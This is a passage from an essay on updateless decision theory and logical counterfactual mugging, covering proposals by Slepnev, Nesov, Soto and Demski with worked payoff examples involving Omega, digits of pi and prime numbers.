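
An agent that can rewrite itself is in this position every day, because tomorrow's version is its successor. So it seems the agent should always choose its policies using its early logical credences, even after the fact in question has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev found this startling, because such an agent would accept bargains for the sake of copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. A later post, *Open problem*, describes the same pressure. Agents seem unstable if they choose policies using beliefs they have updated on logical observations, because their earlier selves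 have a reason to rewrite them.

Nesov replied that observation and calculation affect an updateless agent differently. The agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an observation only where it is in the collection. If it finds a box empty, the worlds where the box is full are still in the collection. It learns from a calculation what every working calculator will display in all of these worlds, which changes what it thinks the worlds are like, or even which worlds there are. This can also change the value of a policy. Nesov did not know how an agent should balance its earlier and later valuations, but thought the answer in this puzzle seemed to be not to pay. In 2009 Nesov had considered the coin and the digit essentially the same and had leaned towards paying in both cases.

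This reply explains why paying feels worse with the digit than with a coin toss. After a coin toss, the agent can say that it pays for the sake of another world in its collection, but after the calculation no such world is left. Slepnev's argument still holds, however, because it concerns the agent before the calculation, when it expects to gain $4,950 by writing a program that pays and nothing by writing one that will later follow Nesov's reasoning.

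### When calculating first is better

Early credences are a poor guide if the agent simply has to bet on the digit. Suppose that the successor program will face Omega's offer and will also get $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly. The agent can choose between three programs:

| Successor program | Expected from the bet | Expected from Omega's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Never calculates, guesses, and pays Omega | $50 | $4,950 |
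| Calculates, answers correctly, and refuses Omega | $100 | $0 |
| Calculates, answers correctly, and pays Omega | $100 | $4,950 |

The agent should write the third program. It wants a successor that learns, and that ignores what it has learned only when Omega asks for money. So an agent can evaluate policies by its early credences and still learn, because the best policy may be to calculate and then act on the result.

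But then much depends on the early credences the agent uses to choose the program. A logical inductor's first credences can be almost anything, so an agent that fixes its policy on the first day may choose a terrible one. If it waits until its credences are sensible, it may already know the digit.

An agent that has calculated a result can't easily go back to not knowing it. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that tried to recover the earlier state by using inductors that see no theorems. This makes the agent uncertain about which axioms are true, which differs from being uncertain about computations. Even without seeing theorems, an inductor that has run for long enough will assign probabilities that reflect the digits of pi.

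Demski's example of the timing problem is an offer that depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose that Omega gives $10,000 if a certain odd 1,024-bit number is prime and asks for $100 if it is composite. About one in 355 such numbers is prime, so a policy of paying loses about $72 on average. If the agent first checks that no prime below 100 divides the number, the chance rises to about one in 85, and the same policy gains about $18. A few rounds of the Miller-Rabin test would then make it almost certain whether the number is prime. The agent has to stop calculating somewhere before it chooses its policy, and nothing in the problem determines where. Easwaran's question about when to stop adding facts about a number therefore affects whether the agent should expect to gain or lose money by paying.

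### Updating on calculations only

In 2024 Martín Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the question has no satisfactory general answer. One reader suggested that an agent should update on its computations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in the more common problems that resemble Newcomb's. It would lose money if Omega often made offers about digits of pi, but the reader doubted that such situations were common. If they were, the agent could make a binding commitment beforehand, for instance by building another agent.

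Soto replied that no sharp line separates computation from observation, and cited the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine denied that there is a clear boundary between statements that are true by their meaning and those that are true because of how the world is. He thought that beliefs are tested against experience together, as a web, and that people could give up any of them, even a law of logic, if enough changes to their other beliefs made that worthwhile. Soto was not sure that this mattered in practice and was willing to assume that all the relevant agents would draw the line in the same place.

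The reader answered that the proposal doesn't need Quine's boundary. An agent has a prior over universes and a channel through which it observes the one it is in. It can update that prior on what it calculates internally but not on what it observes through the channel.

That rule does avoid Quine's objection, because it sorts information by how the agent got it, not by what it means. But it treats reports oddly. Suppose one agent calculates the digit itself and another reads it off a very reliable calculator. They are almost equally sure that the digit is even, yet the first refuses to pay Omega and the second pays. The second agent could change its answer by having an engineer wire the calculator into the agent's own circuits. An agent could follow such a rule, but the rule would depend on how the agent was built, not on any difference between logical and empirical facts. Another reader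 pointed out that unlimited computing power would settle every digit of pi but not how an unseen coin landed. That is a real difference between logical and empirical facts, but it doesn't help here, because both agents have learned about the same digit.

### Learning and being predictable

Soto's main worry about the proposal was that other agents might exploit it. In the game of Chicken, each of two players can be aggressive or give way. Each does best by being aggressive while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. A player who works out what the other will do before choosing, and gives way to aggression, encourages the other to be aggressive. So each player has a reason to commit to aggression before thinking about the other, and if both do this, they end up in conflict. Working out what an opponent will do is a calculation, so an agent that updates on all its calculations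 is open to this pressure.

Soto concludes that every piece of information involves a trade-off. Learning the trillionth digit of pi may help an agent in many situations, but if its actions depend on the digit, it can no longer act together with the version of itself for whom the digit is different. Soto argues that the agent can't escape this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because the same problem arises in that decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can exploit that dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent has fixed its choice in advance.

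Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant. An updateless agent reacts to new information as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can't harm it unless somebody punishes it just for having the information. The program in the table that calculates the digit and still pays Omega behaves this way. Soto agreed, and restated the trade-off as a choice about which future actions should depend on which information. The agent has to make that choice with the beliefs it has at the time, so agents with different beliefs will choose differently and may clash.

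On this version, an agent with good early credences and a complete list of the situations it might face can have the benefits of both learning and commitment. Soto is right that no rule achieves this for every set of starting beliefs, and real agents have neither good early credences about mathematics nor a complete list. Even so, Soto allows that agents may come to recognise large areas of thought as safe, so it doesn't follow that every calculation is dangerous.

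Demski distinguishes two kinds of case in which an agent might decide as its earlier self would have wanted. In all-upside cases, the agent that decides this way benefits regardless of its prior. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is powerful enough to work out the predictor's prediction. If it does so before choosing, it will take both boxes whatever the prediction is, and a predictor that foresees this will leave the closed box empty. The agent does better if it ignores what it could work out and takes only the closed box. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because the agent that pays only loses and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes in. Whether paying is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior. An agent could therefore commit itself firmly in all-upside cases and be much more cautious in cases that depend on digits of pi.

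### Paying every week

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines that Omega returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have handed over $10,000 every week. An updateless agent keeps paying because its prior gives each week's payment the same value as the first. After a hundred weeks it has spent $10,000. Demski expects that many people who would pay once will feel foolish by then, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

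That feeling is a weak argument, since the imagined winnings grow as steadily as the losses. Demski's better argument is about learning. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of being in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward agents whose policy everywhere else is to update on what they see. The agent will then refuse Omega's offers on Earth, even after it becomes certain that it is on Earth. This is the No-mega objection again, but it is stronger here because an agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, which contains many strange worlds like Lizard World. So the usual claim that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging assumes that the prior contains nothing else important.

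Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. Under this condition, the agent always chooses its policy using a prior updated on its observations up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. If the delay were always a year, the agent would pay Omega for about 52 weeks, $5,200 in total, and then stop. Demski uses the condition to show what is missing from the standard theory but does not insist on it. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a wiki entry last edited in May 2026, describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

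An imaginary critic in Demski's post objects that an updateless agent departs from what looks best on Earth only when it has a good reason according to its prior, and that an agent that ignores such reasons will want to rewrite itself. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior is not always a good reason, because agents can be unsure which prior is correct. For example, an AI might have narrowed down the prior that people really hold to two candidates. If acting on a mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct one, people would want the AI to find out which was correct.

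This reply is somewhat persuasive for a digit of pi. A credence of 0.5 in a digit is a stopgap that the agent expects to replace with something better, and it's hard to see why it should determine the agent's choices forever. This is harder to say of a fair coin, because 0.5 may be the best credence anybody could have had before the toss. But Eventual Learning eventually stops the payments in both cases.

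### Proposals from 2025

When Demski wrote that post, it was still a conjecture that updateless agents have no wish to rewrite themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves versions of it. The simplest version assumes that the agent chooses its whole policy at once and that its results depend only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. Then, for every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so rewriting is never strictly better.

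This supports Slepnev's argument in the case of coins. Demski and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved for calculations. One difficulty is the terrible early prior. Another is that the theorems need a list of possible observations, and it is unclear what that list would contain for an agent that changes its mind just by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation, but a statement that describes all of a logical inductor's prices is much too long for the inductor to price.

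They also describe a variant of counterfactual mugging that shows what a solution should look like. The coin is biased, and before the toss every degree of bias is equally likely. Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. Then, in the official toss, it asks for $10 on heads, or gives $100 on tails if the agent would have paid. Suppose that all ten practice tosses land heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 11/12, and a policy of paying is worth

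$$\tfrac{1}{12} \times 100 - \tfrac{11}{12} \times 10 \approx -0.83$$

dollars. If Omega's prediction assumes the same practice tosses that the agent saw, the agent should refuse. But Omega might instead give the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay whatever it saw, because paying after ten heads also makes it more likely to receive $100 in cases where the practice tosses went differently.

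An updateless agent therefore takes evidence into account exactly when Omega's imagined case includes the same evidence. The student's replies about the calculator depended on Omega in the same way. If calculations work like practice tosses, an agent should use any partial results that Omega would leave in place, such as the check for small prime factors, and set aside only the result that Omega replaces. This gives a sensible stopping point in the primality example if Omega's method is known. Nobody has yet written a theory of logical credences that makes an agent reason like this.

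Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) tries to limit what a prior can require of an agent. It divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain. If there is no agreement, the agent follows the policy of an ordinary agent that updates on everything. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, a rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining.

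In Demski's own example, an AI starts out 50% confident that people value puppies and 50% confident that they value rainbows. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the AI would do in the world where the other is true matters just as much. Making rainbows in both worlds then has an expected value of 100, while giving each world what its people value has an expected value of 95. An updateless AI will therefore make rainbows even after it has learned that people value puppies. Bargaining prevents this because the fallback is better than rainbows under the puppy hypothesis. One reader objected that if all worlds really matter equally under both hypotheses, rainbows are the better choice. Demski answered that the bargain is better by people's true values, whichever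 they are.

For the digit of pi, the fallback is to calculate the digit and refuse Omega, which yields nothing under either parity. Paying would gain $10,000 under the "odd" hypothesis but lose $100 under the "even" one. Since paying is worse than the fallback under "even", the agent refuses. Suppose instead that Omega asks for $100 whichever parity the digit has, and gives $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the parity been different. Paying then leaves the agent $9,900 better off under both hypotheses, so it pays. Its payment benefits it in the impossible case, but it pays only because it gets $10,000 in return in the real one. The method has trouble when the hypotheses include exact opposites, because any gain under one is a loss under the other and the product of the gains can't rise above zero.
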